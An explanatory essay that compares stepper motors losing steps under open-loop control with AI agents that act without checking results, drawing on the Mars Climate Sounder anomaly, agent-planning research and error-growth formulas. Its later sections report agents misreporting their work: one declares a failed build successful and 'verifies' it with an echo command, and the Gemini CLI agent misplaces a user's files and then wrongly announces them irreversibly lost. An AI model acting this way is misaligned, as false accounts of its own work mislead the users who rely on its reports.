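# AI agents that run multi-step plans without checking the result: the stepper-motor comparison

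## Open-loop control and how a stepper motor loses its position

A stepper motor is an electric motor that turns through a small fixed angle, called a step, each time its controller sends a command. Most machines that use these motors have no sensor on the shaft, and the controller calculates where the shaft should be by counting the commands it has sent. The count goes up even if the shaft doesn't move, so after a missed step the controller has the wrong position and no way to detect the error.

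An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as files, databases, web pages or a shell, usually over many steps. An ordinary program called the harness runs the model's tool calls and returns the results. An agent that takes many actions in a row without checking their effects looks much like a motor controller that tracks position by counting its own commands. Whether the similarity goes deeper depends on how the motor fails.

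The Mars Climate Sounder, an instrument on NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, measures the Martian atmosphere by pointing small telescopes at the planet's horizon. A geared stepper motor tilts the telescopes in increments of about 0.1 degrees. On 11 December 2006, after eleven weeks of trouble-free observation, this drive began stopping a few steps away from where the flight software had sent it. Jau and Kass (2008), in *The Mars Climate Sounder In-Flight Positioning Anomaly*, count 203 such errors, one of them from before launch. Most of the errors the team could measure were four steps, enough to shift the view by 0.4 degrees, or about 10 kilometres of altitude at the Martian horizon. The software continued through its table of pointing commands as if the telescopes were in the right place. Later moves did not change the size of the error, which lasted until the drive went back to a reference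 mark and restarted its count.

The *actual state* is the real condition of the motor, file or database. The *believed state* is what the controller or agent takes that condition to be. In a motor controller, the believed state is only a number in a register, and the term doesn't imply a mind. *Drift* is a gap between the two states that persists or grows.

A control textbook from Pearson defines an *open-loop* controller as one that computes its next action without measuring the output it controls, and a *closed-loop* controller as one that measures the output and uses the measurement. Real machines often mix the two. The Sounder's drive ran open-loop except at two angles, 0 and 105.7 degrees, where it had optical sensors. Its software checked for a signal whenever the drive should have been passing one of them.

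### How the rotor follows its commands

The usual stepper in small machines is a two-phase hybrid motor with 200 steps per turn, or 1.8 degrees per step. Its rotor contains a permanent magnet and has 50 teeth around its edge. The stator, which is the fixed part, has two sets of coils called phases, and the currents in them together produce a magnetic field. The rotor turns until its teeth line up with that field. When the driver electronics reverse the current in one phase, the field turns by a quarter of an electrical cycle, and the rotor follows by a quarter of the distance between two teeth. The teeth are 7.2 degrees apart, so each step is 1.8 degrees, as Oriental Motor's *Basics of Stepper Motors* shows. After four such changes, the currents are back where they began and the rotor has advanced by one tooth, so a full turn of the shaft takes 50 cycles.

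Nothing locks the rotor in place at each step. It behaves more like a weight on a spring, with the field supplying the spring. Bodson, Sato and Silver, in *Spontaneous Speed Reversals in Stepper Motors*, give the torque as a constant of the motor, times the current, times the sine of the difference between the electrical angle of the field and the shaft angle multiplied by the number of pole pairs. A 200-step motor has 50 pole pairs. If *e* is the angle by which the shaft lags behind its commanded position, the formula becomes

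torque = T_max × sin(50 × *e*)

where T_max is the largest torque the motor can produce at that current. With no lag there is no torque, so a motor that pushes against a load always trails its command slightly. A load that needs half the maximum torque holds the rotor back by 30 electrical degrees, which is 0.6 degrees at the shaft or a third of a step, according to Labriola (2021), in *Open Loop Step Motor Error Sources*. The torque peaks at a lag of one full step, 1.8 degrees. Past that point it weakens as the lag grows, and at two full steps, 3.6 degrees, it is zero. Beyond two steps the sign changes and the torque pushes the rotor further from its target, until it comes to rest one whole tooth away, at 7.2 degrees.

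### Why steps go missing in fours

The sine curve repeats every 7.2 degrees, so an unloaded rotor has fifty equally stable resting positions per turn for any given setting of the currents, and only one of them is the commanded position.

*Pull-out torque* is the largest load a motor can carry at a given speed without falling out of step with its field. Mitra and Afshar, in *Sensorless Stall Detection for Stepper Motors*, a Texas Instruments application note, add that this limit falls as the speed increases and rises with the current. When the load exceeds it, the rotor lags past the peak of the curve, where any further lag leaves it less torque to recover. If the overload is brief, the rotor drops into the next resting place, four steps behind, and follows the field from there. In a longer overload, the motor loses eight or twelve steps, or stops. *How to prevent step losses with Stepper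 Motors*, a tutorial from the motor manufacturer Faulhaber, states that a stepper cannot lose just one step. At low speed it loses a multiple of four, and at high speed it stops turning. A *lost step* is one that the controller commanded and counted but the shaft never made, and lost steps nearly always come in multiples of four.

The rule is only approximate. Real motors depart from a perfect sine, and Kollmorgen's drive documentation page *Standard Mode* says the shaft often "tips" at a lag of 45 to 65 electrical degrees, well short of the ideal 90. Friction can also hold a stopped rotor slightly off its resting place. When the number of missing steps is not a multiple of four, Faulhaber advises checking the signals from the electronics, since the motor alone is unlikely to have caused the fault. On the Sounder, Jau and Kass found at least four errors of two steps and several that looked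 like overshoots, which a simple slip under load does not explain. They never found the root cause. The four-step errors fit the theory well, but they do not prove that an ordinary overload caused them.

### What one slip does to later moves

Suppose a motor drives a carriage along a screw, moving it 8 millimetres per turn, and the rotor slips only once, on the first move. Each step moves the carriage 0.04 millimetres, so a slip of four steps is 0.16 millimetres.

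| Command | Steps sent | Position by the counter | Actual position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go out to 100 mm (one slip on the way) | +2,500 | 100.00 mm | 99.84 mm |
| Come back to 40 mm | −1,500 | 40.00 mm | 39.84 mm |
| Go out to 70 mm | +750 | 70.00 mm | 69.84 mm |
| Return to the start | −1,750 | 0.00 mm | −0.16 mm |

Every move after the first is the right length but ends in the wrong place. If the carriage drills holes, the later holes are correctly spaced from one another but are all offset by 0.16 millimetres relative to the earlier ones. Further slips in the same direction of travel add to the offset. A slip on the way back has the opposite sign, because the rotor lags in whichever direction it is moving, so two slips can cancel and leave the carriage in the correct position even though both moves failed.

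Steppers also have an ordinary positioning error that, unlike the error from a slip, does not carry over from step to step. Manufacturers specify it at 3 to 6 percent of a step, according to Labriola's survey, or at around 0.09 degrees for a 1.8-degree motor. On the screw above, that is 0.002 millimetres, an eightieth of the error from a slip. It comes mostly from small irregularities in the teeth and coils, which shift each resting place slightly. The next command moves the rotor to a new resting place, whose error replaces the previous one, so the shaft is no further off after a million steps than after one.

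Backlash, the slack in a screw or gear, is also bounded. In *Modular multi-axis stepper motor driver with remote control for use in microscopy*, Fischer, Grass and Fischer (2025) moved a microscope stage back and forth and compared its measured position with the commanded one. Depending on the direction of approach, the same command left the stage in positions more than ten microsteps apart. A microstep is a fraction of a full step, which the driver makes by setting intermediate currents. Ten microsteps on that stage are about 0.8 micrometres, while a single slip of four full steps would put it 40 micrometres out of position.

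So a motor can be very accurate from step to step and still end a long job in the wrong place. The data sheet gives the small, bounded error of each step, but whether the motor slips depends on the load, which the manufacturer cannot know.

### Why the controller's count gives no warning

Texas Instruments' *Closed Loop Stepper Motor Design With Encoder for Stall-Detection Reference Design* (2017) describes an open-loop arrangement for comparison. The controller produces two signals, one that pulses once per step and one that sets the direction. A driver chip turns the pulses into coil currents that turn the motor, and no signal returns to the controller. Acarnley's textbook *Stepping Motors* explains that under open-loop control a counter can record only how many step commands the controller has sent, with no guarantee that the motor executed them. Under closed-loop control, pulses from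 a position detector change the count, so the counter holds the actual position of the load.

The four-step rule makes a slip harder to notice. After a slip of exactly four steps, the rotor is one tooth further back but aligned with the coils as before, so the field does not correct its position and the currents keep driving it with normal torque. If the rotor had ended up one or two steps away, the field would have pulled it back or pushed it on, and it would have moved visibly. After a four-step slip, the drive can run normally for hours, and an observer watching only the motor would see nothing wrong.

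Power loss can also make a stepper motor lose its position, though this is rarer. Machine Design's *Avoiding step loss* describes drives that do not retain their point in the four-step cycle when the power goes off. On restarting, the motor jumps by the difference between the rotor's actual position and the position the drive starts from. The article suggests saving the drive's control bits before switching off, so that the drive can restart at the same point in the cycle. This works only if nobody has turned the shaft in the meantime.

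### What makes a motor slip

The simplest cause of lost steps is overload. The load may be too heavy from the start, or it may grow. Faulhaber describes motors that run normally for a long time and then begin to lose steps because worn bearings or some outside event have changed the load. Fast acceleration has the same effect, since the motor must supply the torque that the load needs plus the inertia of everything it moves multiplied by the acceleration. The motor also has less torque available at high speed, because the turning rotor induces a voltage in the coils, the back-EMF, which reduces the current and therefore the torque. A move that works every time at half speed may therefore slip at full speed with the same load.

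Resonance is a less obvious cause, because it can make even a motor with torque to spare lose its position. The magnetic field holds the rotor like a spring, so the rotor overshoots at the end of a step and swings back and forth before it settles. If the next command arrives during a backward swing, the rotor starts that step behind, and if commands arrive at the natural frequency of the swing, the lag grows from step to step. Bodson and colleagues calculated that if the first backward swing after a single step exceeds half a step, repeated commands can increase the lag to a full step. The next command then makes it two full steps, where the torque reverses.

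Their test motor, with steps of 7.5 degrees and 12 pole pairs, had a natural frequency of 41.7 hertz, or 52 turns per minute. Away from resonance, it followed its commands well at speeds up to 250 turns per minute, but between about 43 and 55 it did not. At 49 it seemed to stall, though the recording showed it switching rapidly between moving forward and moving backward at three times the speed. At 51 the backward stretches lasted longer. A second laboratory saw a 1.8-degree hybrid motor run backward for several whole turns under forward commands. When a motor runs backward in this way, each command adds one step to the counter but moves the shaft back three steps, so the gap between the counted and actual positions grows by four steps.

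Machine Design's *Why open-loop steppers lose steps, and how to solve the problem* adds several mechanical and electrical causes. Near the speed at which the power supply can no longer force full current into the coils, the driver may switch back and forth between two operating modes and add to the ringing. Slack in a gear train lets the motor turn freely for an instant and then hit the load. In a belt drive, the resonant frequency changes with the carriage's position, so the same motor with the same load can complete a move from one starting point and fail from another. A successful test at one position is therefore little evidence of reliability at the next.

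A shaft can also move while the coils have no current. No step command is involved, and the count stays where it was.

### What the remedies prevent and what they measure

The simplest remedy is spare torque. *Avoiding step loss* recommends a margin of 30 percent over the published torque curve at the most demanding point of the job. The margin makes slips rarer but doesn't reveal those that still occur. It also works only if the motor delivers the torque the designer expects. The Sounder's engineers learned that their flight controller drew much less torque from the motor than they had expected, and fell far short of the required factor of two at the low end of the supply voltage. They corrected the settings and resumed scanning in May 2007, but the drive produced four more errors almost at once. Either the new margin was still too small or torque was never the main problem.

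*Homing* corrects position error after it has occurred. The controller drives the motor slowly towards a switch or hard stop at a known position and resets the counter on arrival. Returning software to a saved state corrects errors in a similar way. Where there is no switch, some machines drive the motor against the stop for longer than the full travel could require, deliberately losing steps where the loss does no harm. Mitra and Afshar object to the wasted effort, noise and mechanical wear. The Sounder used an optical sensor that responded over as many as six steps, too wide a range to fix a position by itself. Its software scanned the whole range, computed the centre, and used the phase of the coil currents to identify the exact step.

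Homing can also measure drift, if the controller compares the count on arrival with the expected count. The difference is the net drift since the last homing. It doesn't show when a slip happened or whether two slips cancelled. The Sounder's sensors had these limits and others. They couldn't register an error smaller than three steps, and the software reported errors only at the end of a sequence of moves. Jau and Kass write that they almost never knew which move had gone wrong. Everything the instrument recorded between the slip and the reset was suspect.

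The team used the scientific data to estimate the size of each error. The brightness of the Martian atmosphere changes with altitude in a regular way, so they could use the shift in a brightness profile to calculate how far the telescopes were off, to within about one step for errors under a degree. They could not determine the size of errors near the poles, where the atmosphere varied too quickly, or in sequences with no view of the horizon between the error and the reset.

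A third approach is *stall detection*, which needs no sensor. Back-EMF is proportional to speed and vanishes when the rotor stops, so a driver chip that monitors it can infer a stall. Most schemes read the coil voltage when the current passes through zero. Mitra and Afshar note that the signal is faint at low speed and hard to measure at high speed, and that the current never stays at zero in full-step operation. Other methods infer the back-EMF from the timing of the driver's switching, and a change in supply voltage or temperature can make them miss a stall or report a false one. Mitra and Afshar's own chips measure how fast the current decays while the supply is disconnected, which removes most of the dependence on voltage. This method relies on the back-EMF shifting in phase as the load grows, before the rotor stalls. Their note promotes those chips, so it may overstate the weaknesses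 of rival methods, but users report similar limits. Fischer and colleagues, who used a driver from another maker, warn that its stall detection misses stalls at low speed and needs separate tuning for each stage.

Even a perfect stall detector can detect only whether the motor is moving, as Monolithic Power Systems' *No More Missed Steps* points out, not how many steps it has missed. After an alarm, the step count is unreliable, and the controller can correct it only by homing. If the rotor slips by one tooth and carries on, it may be turning again before the detector registers anything unusual. Analog Devices' *AN-003* describes the same limit for a feature that slows the motor under heavy load, since the motor still runs open-loop and tracking its position requires an encoder.

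An *encoder* measures rotation directly. Texas Instruments' design uses a disc with light and dark lines that gives 4,000 counts per turn, or 20 per full step, so a slip of four steps shows up as 80 missing counts. The designer decides how the circuit responds to a slip. The Texas Instruments circuit only lights a warning lamp. The Monolithic Power Systems circuit reads a magnetic sensor every millisecond, subtracts the measured position from the commanded one, and keeps stepping until the difference is nearly zero. *Stepping Motors* describes the strictest form, in which the controller holds back each command until the detector has confirmed the previous step, so the motor cannot lose synchronism.

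Fischer and colleagues offer a compromise called "open-loop with pull-ins". The motor first completes its move without feedback. The controller then reads the encoder, commands a correction for any difference from the target position, and repeats this until the stage is within tolerance or the controller reaches a set number of tries. It then stops making corrections. In their fully closed mode, the corrections continue indefinitely, which helps when heat or an outside force slowly moves the stage off target.

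Encoders have limitations too. An encoder on the stage can detect slack in the screw that one on the motor shaft would miss. Incremental encoders, the common kind, only measure motion from their position at power-up, so they still need homing to find an absolute position. If the controller has the wrong ratio of encoder counts to motor steps, it will report false errors and move a stage that was already in the right place.

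### When open-loop operation makes sense

Even so, most steppers run open-loop, often for good reasons. *Stepping Motors* lists simplicity and the resulting low cost as advantages. Collins, in *When does open-loop stepper control still make sense?*, adds that there is no feedback loop to tune and no sensor to wire up. She also notes that a closed-loop motor holding a load keeps making small corrections and never quite stands still, while an open-loop motor does. This is less of a problem in some designs. The controller from Monolithic Power Systems ignores errors smaller than about three microsteps, and pull-in corrections end once the stage has arrived.

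The stronger argument for leaving out the encoder comes from NMB Technologies' *Stepping Motor Engineering*, which says that a step motor of the right size for its load should never miss a step, so an encoder is an unnecessary expense. NMB sells motors, and Labriola, who stresses the errors of open-loop drives, founded a company that sells closed-loop ones. They disagree mostly about how much a designer can know in advance. In a desktop printer, the case for leaving out the sensor is very good because the load hardly changes, the carriage can return to a switch before each job, and a slip only spoils a sheet of paper. The case weakens as loads become less predictable, as the interval between homings grows, or when a misplaced part could damage the machine or hurt someone.

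The Sounder's designers had tested a copy of the drive in advance. It completed 3.5 million cycles, twice the planned lifetime, and stalled once, in the cold. But the test used a different controller, which drew more torque from the motor. In flight, the errors began at about 5 percent of the tested life. Jau, Kass and their colleagues adopted new tables of pointing commands and stopped aiming the telescopes more than 10 degrees below the horizon, so they lost most views of the surface. By the time of their paper, no more errors had appeared, and the instrument was collecting about 90 percent of the planned science. Many of the earlier errors had occurred within the range they kept, so the restriction alone does not explain why the errors stopped.

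## How AI agents come to run several steps without looking

A stepper motor usually runs open-loop because its designer left out the sensor. Most AI agents are built to return the result of each action to the model before it produces the next one. They run open-loop when developers cut back on that feedback to save time or money, or when a result comes back but doesn't affect what the agent does next.

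### One turn of the agent loop

*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) calls the standard design the *agent loop* and finds it in 42 of 70 open-source agent projects. In this design, a single language model chooses every action by reading its *context*, which is all the text it receives each time it runs: the user's request, a description of each tool, and a record of everything that has happened so far.

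Suppose a user asks which region had the highest sales last quarter. The harness sends the context to the model, and the model produces a short structured text that names a tool, such as a database query, and its inputs. The model has no direct access to the database, so the harness reads the text, runs the query, and adds the result to the context with an identifier that links it to the call. The model then runs again on the longer context and produces either another call or an answer.

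After every step, the harness passes on whatever text the tool produces. This looks like the strictest form of motor control, in which a detector confirms each step by measuring the shaft, but the tool's text is not necessarily a measurement of the result.

The loop is also expensive. One drawback listed in Anthropic's *Advanced Tool Use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) is that each call needs a full pass through the model. Each pass also rereads the earlier results. If an agent makes 20 lookups and each returns 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and providers bill for), the model reads the first result 20 times, the second 19 times, and so on. In total, it reads 210,000 tokens to use 20,000 tokens of data. Providers often charge less for text they have already processed, so the real bill is lower, but developers still have good reason to look for a shortcut on long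 tasks.

### Writing the whole plan first

One shortcut is to have the model write the complete plan before any tool runs. ReWOO and LLMCompiler, two designs from 2023, are early examples. In ReWOO, a planner writes every step, with placeholders for later results. Workers then run the steps, and a final model call turns the results into an answer. LLMCompiler also works out which calls depend on one another, so independent ones can run at the same time.

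The planner lacks the information the agent would have gained along the way. A placeholder can carry an earlier result into a later step, but the result can't change which step comes next. If a search for a person returns the page of someone else with the same name, the next step will extract a date of birth from the wrong page, and the step after that will use that date to calculate an age.

In return, a ten-step task may need two passes through the model instead of eleven. Running independent steps in parallel also saves time. In Wei's hypothetical example, a bug fix takes 11 turns in an agent loop but 6 rounds when the harness can run independent steps together. This assumes that the planner recognises every independent step and that the model carries each one out correctly. A fixed plan also makes it harder for instructions planted in a web page to divert the agent.

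Wei describes three more recent designs that keep the early plan but follow it less strictly. Plan-and-Act (2025) trains one model to write high-level plans for web tasks and another to turn them into actions. Routine (2025) puts a structured script between the planner and the program that executes it, and raised the accuracy of multi-step tool calls in a business setting from 41 to 96 percent. Task-Decoupled Planning (2026) divides a task into a graph of smaller goals, each with its own context, and used up to 82 percent fewer tokens. These results are good evidence for planning ahead but weaker evidence for acting without feedback, since Task-Decoupled Planning, for one, can add, remove and reorder its smaller goals during the run.

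A plan can also contain *checks*, which compare the actual state with the expected state at that point in the plan. In Wei's own proposal, each step has a contract that its output must satisfy. If the output breaks the contract, the harness first retries the step, then tries a local repair, and requests a new plan only if both fail. The planner has to specify in advance what a good result looks like, which is easy when a test suite should pass but hard for a literature search. Wei has not built the system or run experiments with it.

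*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models plan with and without seeing results. In one test, the models wrote a complete plan with all its tool calls. In the other, they received a partly finished task with the results so far and chose the next one to three actions. A language model judged the answers. All 12 models did worse on complete plans. GPT-5 was correct on 74.5 percent of complete plans and 77.4 percent of next steps, while the older GPT-4o was correct on 19.5 and 57.6 percent.

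Part of that gap arises because a complete plan has more places to go wrong than the next few actions, regardless of feedback. The mistakes the judge looked for included invented facts and invented intermediate results, and every model made more of these in complete plans. For GPT-5, they appeared in 3.8 percent of complete plans and in none of the next-step answers. For one of the smaller Qwen models, the figures were 32.8 and 1.3 percent. Length alone is a less convincing explanation for these errors, because a planner that can't see a result has to assume one.

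Sun and colleagues also added irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones. GPT-5's score on complete plans fell from 77.3 to 55.4 percent, but its next-step score fell only from 85.3 to 78.7 percent. Even so, the gap between its original scores suggests that a strong model may lose fairly little by planning a familiar kind of task without checking results along the way. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

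### Scripts and batches

An agent can also skip feedback by writing a program that makes its tool calls. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* documents one such feature, which the company introduced in November 2025. The model writes a Python script in which each tool appears as a function, and the script runs in an isolated container. At each tool call, the script pauses until the harness supplies the result, which goes to the script and never enters the model's context. The model runs again only after the script has finished, and then it sees what the script printed.

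Suppose an agent has to find out which of 20 employees have overspent their budgets. In the ordinary loop, it makes 20 separate calls and reads thousands of expense lines. A script can look up all 20, add up the expenses and print only the names of those over the limit, which reduces hundreds of kilobytes to a few lines.

The savings depend on the task. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, Anthropic found that scripts cut billed input tokens by about 38 percent with no change in accuracy. On two web research benchmarks, scripts improved performance by an average of 11 percent and used 24 percent fewer input tokens, so the results the model didn't see were apparently mostly clutter. On τ²-bench, a customer service simulation in which each turn needs only one or two calls in sequence, scores stayed the same and the cost rose by about 8 percent. Anthropic advises against scripts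 where the model has to reason about one result before it makes the next call. A script saves money by skipping passes through the model, which it can't do in such tasks.

Scripts can contain checks, and Anthropic's examples include several. One script tests a list of servers and stops at the first healthy one. Another uses a file's size to determine whether to read all of it. But the model has to write each condition before it gets any results, so the script only catches problems that the model wrote a check for.

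This matters most for a *silent failure*, in which a failed step returns something that looks normal. A *loud failure* returns an error message. One of Anthropic's sample scripts adds up revenue for five regions and prints the name of the region with the highest total. If the database returned an error message for one region, the script would crash, because it expects data in a fixed format. If the database returned an empty list instead, that region's total would be zero, and the script might name the wrong region in what looked to the model like an ordinary answer. Adding a line of code that stops the script when a list is empty would make this failure loud.

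Another sample script downloads a server log, keeps the lines that contain the word "ERROR" in capitals, and prints how many it found. The same page shows a typical message from a failed tool, which begins "Error: Query timeout". If the log tool failed with that message, the script would treat the message as the log, find no lines containing "ERROR", and print that it found 0 errors. An agent that read the raw text would have a fair chance of spotting the problem, but the script would already have discarded that text.

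Agents that operate a graphical screen can also open the loop by sending a batch of clicks and keystrokes before they take the next screenshot. This saves a pass through the model for every action after the first. But if the first click opens an unexpected dialog box, the remaining keystrokes go into the box. The program that sends the clicks can guard against this only if it can also read the screen. Anthropic doesn't allow scripts to call its tools for operating a computer or a browser, so the model has to call them directly.

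### When only a status comes back

Many tools return very little even when the agent calls them one at a time. A command may return only a short message or an exit status, a number that is 0 for success by convention, so the agent doesn't see the new state. This saves a few hundred tokens at most, but the tool's author also avoids writing code to read and describe that state.

A status usually shows whether a command ran as written, which can differ from whether it did what the agent intended. In a Hacker News discussion mirrored on the site frontpage, one programmer demonstrated this with the Linux command `mv a ../notexist`. If the folder `notexist` exists, the command moves the file `a` into it. If it doesn't, the command moves the file up one level and renames it `notexist`. The exit status is 0 in both cases, so an agent that meant to move the file into a folder can misplace it and still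 get a report of success.

A *read-back*, a check that reads the thing just changed instead of the message about the change, would expose the mistake. Here, the agent would list the contents of `notexist` and discover that it is a file. Adding a slash to the end of the destination would also prevent the mistake, because the command then fails with an error if the folder is missing.

Sometimes the status is wrong. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a tool takes longer than about four minutes to answer a script, the script's return code is 0, its normal output is empty, and the only sign of trouble is a timeout message in a separate error stream. Anthropic sends that stream to the model too, and the model typically tries again. A harness that forwarded only the return code would report success for a call that never got an answer. Even the full message doesn't show whether the tool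 did its work, since it may have finished after the script stopped waiting. Trying again is harmless if the call was a query, but it might charge a customer twice if the call was a payment.

Stall detectors in motors have the same weakness, since they register movement but not position.

### Results that make no difference

An agent can also receive a complete and accurate result and carry on as if the result were different. The loop is then effectively open, even though the feedback is in the agent's context. Ignoring the result saves nothing, because the agent has already made the call, waited for the result and used the tokens.

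A closed-loop motor controller subtracts the measured position from the commanded one, but an ordinary agent loop makes no such comparison. The harness adds the result to the context, and whether it affects the next action depends on how the model interprets it. Often the expected result isn't written down anywhere, so there is nothing definite to compare the actual result with. A model can make the comparison itself by stating the expected result before a call, and a harness can enforce the comparison with a contract like Wei's.

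Users in the Hacker News discussion describe several cases that illustrate the problem, though these are anecdotes without full records. One user had an agent work through a to-do list. The agent reached an item that was already ticked off and found a folder full of the files that the item called for. It deleted them and wrote new ones, even though the tick and the files were both evidence that the job was done.

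Another user posted part of a transcript in which an agent was trying to build a program. After a failed test run, the agent declared the build successful and then ran a command to verify it. The command was `echo`, which prints whatever text follows it, and the agent had written that the build had succeeded. The harness returned that text as the result. This is very close to a motor controller counting its own pulses, because the agent got back only a copy of what it had sent.

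A script can prevent some of this by comparing the expected and actual results in code and stopping the run if they differ, however the model would have interpreted the mismatch. The build agent could have tested whether the compiled file existed and was newer than the source code. But a check that the model writes can also verify nothing, like the `echo` command.

### The Gemini CLI incident

Gemini CLI is a command-line coding agent from Google. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* reports that it deleted files belonging to Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, on 21 July 2025. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) retells Gupta's post-mortem. In both accounts, the agent failed to create a folder, moved files into it anyway, and destroyed all but one of them.

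The ending is wrong. A later comment on frontpage quotes Gupta's correction to his bug report, in which he wrote that a deeper search had found the files in the root folder of his C: drive. The agent had lost track of them, which makes the case less dramatic but more like the stepper motor.

Gupta had asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files there to "anuraag_xyz project". The agent replied that it couldn't rename its own working folder and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files into it. In a Windows path, two dots stand for the folder one level up, which here was Gupta's desktop. The table shows the commands reported in the discussion.

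| Command or event | Believed state afterwards | Actual state, given the later find | Read-back that would show the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` | A new, empty folder is on the desktop | The desktop has no such folder | List the desktop by its full path |
| `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` | The files are in the new folder | The loose files have gone to another part of the drive, and the subfolders have stayed | Count the files in the new folder |
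| The agent lists the working folder | The move worked, except for the subfolders | No change | List the destination as well |
| The agent moves the subfolders one by one | Everything is in the new folder | The working folder is empty, and the new folder is still missing from the desktop | Look for the first subfolder before moving the second |
| Gupta can't find the folder and asks the agent to undo the moves | The files are lost | The files are in the root folder of the C: drive | Search the whole drive |

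The agent's assumed state first differed from the actual state at the first command, when no file had moved yet and checking the result would have taken one extra call. Every later command relied on the same wrong destination, much as a stepper motor that has slipped once makes moves of the right length from the wrong starting point.

It isn't clear why the first command went wrong. Gupta originally wrote that `mkdir` had failed silently and that `move` had then given every file the same name, so that each overwrote the one before. He also wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had used AI to help with the analysis. Several commenters doubted his explanation. Two pointed out that Windows refuses to move several files to a single file name. One of them added that overwriting should have left the last file on the desktop, and guessed that `mkdir` had worked but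 that the two dots had led somewhere unexpected. Another commenter suggested looking in the root folder. The discovery of the files rules out overwriting and fits both guesses, but it doesn't explain why the path led there.

The agent did look at the result of its first move. It listed the working folder, noticed that the subfolders were still there and moved them too. But it was checking only the folder it had moved files from. That folder ends up empty whether the files went to the right place or the wrong one, so the agent needed to check the destination to know whether the move had worked.

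The destination was hard for the agent to inspect. It said repeatedly that it could see only inside the project folder, yet its shell commands had moved files out of that folder, so it could write to places its ordinary tools couldn't read. WinBuzzer took Gupta's request to mean a new subfolder inside the working folder, which would have kept the files in view, but the agent's command placed the folder one level up.

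The kind of read-back matters too. If the two dots did lead to the wrong place, listing `"..\anuraag_xyz project"` through the same shell would have looked there as well, found the folder, and passed. A full path to the desktop would have avoided this. Similarly, an encoder on the motor shaft misses slack in the screw because the slack is between the encoder and the load.

When the agent couldn't find the folder, it announced "I have lost your data" and called the failure irreversible. It had no measurement to support this and knew only that the files were missing from the places it could read. It had first believed, wrongly, that the files were safe in a new folder, and now believed, also wrongly, that they were gone for good. Gupta believed the announcement, and later wrote that the agent's replies and the AI analysis that followed had "sent me down a bad rabbit hole".

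## How errors grow over a long run

The Gemini CLI agent went wrong at its first command, and every later command built on the mistake. Over a long run, the effect of such errors depends on how often an agent makes them and what happens to them afterwards. Simple formulas describe both, though real agents fit them only roughly.

### Success without repair

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of what happened at other steps, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then

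P(n) = pⁿ

With *p* = 0.99, the agent completes 10 steps 90 percent of the time and 100 steps 37 percent of the time. It almost never completes 1,000.

An agent's *horizon length* is the number of steps it can complete without error at a stated success rate *s*, often 50 percent. Setting pⁿ equal to *s* and solving for *n* gives

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

At *p* = 0.99, the horizon is about 69 steps for a success rate of 50 percent, 22 steps for 80 percent, and one step for 99 percent. The horizon is almost exactly inversely proportional to the error rate, so an improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent per step lengthens the 50 percent horizon from 69 steps to 693, though it adds only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps.

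### What repair changes

The formula assumes that the first error is permanent. This is nearly true for a stepper motor between two homings, since only a second slip in the opposite direction can undo the first. But an agent can notice a mistake and fix it, so its work may go from correct to wrong and back many times.

Let *e* be the chance that a correct state goes wrong at any step, and *r* the chance that a wrong state is correct again after the next one. If *c* is the share of runs in a correct state, then *c* × *e* of them go wrong at each step and (1 − *c*) × *r* recover. In the long run these flows balance, which gives

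c = r / (e + r)

With *e* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.5, the long-run share of correct states is 98 percent. With *r* = 0.05, meaning the agent fixes an existing error only once in 20 steps, it is still 83 percent. That is also the agent's chance of being in a correct state after 100 steps, compared with 37 percent for an agent that never fixes anything. The long-run share doesn't depend on the number of steps, so the risk of being in an incorrect state levels off when the agent repairs errors, whereas without repair it keeps rising toward certainty.

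The share *c* describes the state at one moment, though, and gives little information about the earlier steps. With *e* = 0.01, about 63 percent of 100-step runs go wrong at least once, however quickly the agent recovers. An error lasts 1/*r* steps on average, or 20 steps at *r* = 0.05. If the agent sends a payment or deletes a folder during those steps, fixing the state later may not help.

### Where the assumptions fail

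Both formulas assume that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Real steps vary in difficulty, and an agent that has misread an instruction will probably misread it again. Models also tend to make more errors when their own earlier errors are in their context, an effect researchers call self-conditioning. But some wrong steps, such as opening an irrelevant file, do no damage.

The single repair rate is probably the least realistic assumption. An agent may fix a loud failure almost at once and never find a silent one. If half of all errors are loud, with *r* = 0.5, and half are silent, with *r* = 0, the average repair rate is 0.25, and the formula puts 96 percent of runs in a correct state in the long run. But the silent errors are never repaired, so only about 60 percent of runs are in a correct state after 100 steps, and the share keeps falling. A developer who judged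 an agent by how often it recovers from error messages would greatly overestimate how well it does on long runs.

### Four kinds of growth

So far we have treated each state as either right or wrong, but errors also vary in size. Suppose an agent converts the expenses in a ledger from euros to dollars and adds them up. The table shows four mistakes it could make.

| Kind of error | Example | After 400 entries | After 1,600 entries |
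|---|---|---|---|
| Steady bias | The agent rounds every amount down to the cent | The total is about $2 too low | About $8 too low |
| Independent random error | It rounds to the nearest cent | The total is typically off by 6 cents | Typically off by 12 cents |
| One-off jump | It leaves out one expense of $50 near the start | The total is $50 too low | Still $50 too low |
| Error that breeds others | It misfiles one entry and uses it as a pattern for others, so the number of wrong entries doubles every 100 entries | 16 entries are wrong | Nearly all are wrong |

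A steady bias grows in proportion to the number of steps. Independent random errors partly cancel, so their typical total grows only with the square root of the number of steps, and four times as many steps give twice the error. A one-time jump stays the same size as the run continues. Errors that cause further errors can grow exponentially, but not for long, because fewer and fewer correct entries remain to be affected.

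When a stepper motor loses a step, its position error jumps once. Averaging over many runs makes such jumps easy to mistake for gradual drift. If each of 100 ledgers loses $50 at a random moment, the average total falls gradually, even though each ledger drops all at once.

Serval (2026, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*) closely reproduced the lost step in a language model. Qwen3-8B, a small open model running without its reasoning mode, processed a ledger one record at a time and wrote down at each step how many records it had handled. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of the model's answers at about step 100 to make the count ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the changed number, and 16 to 20 steps later its count was still exactly ten too high.

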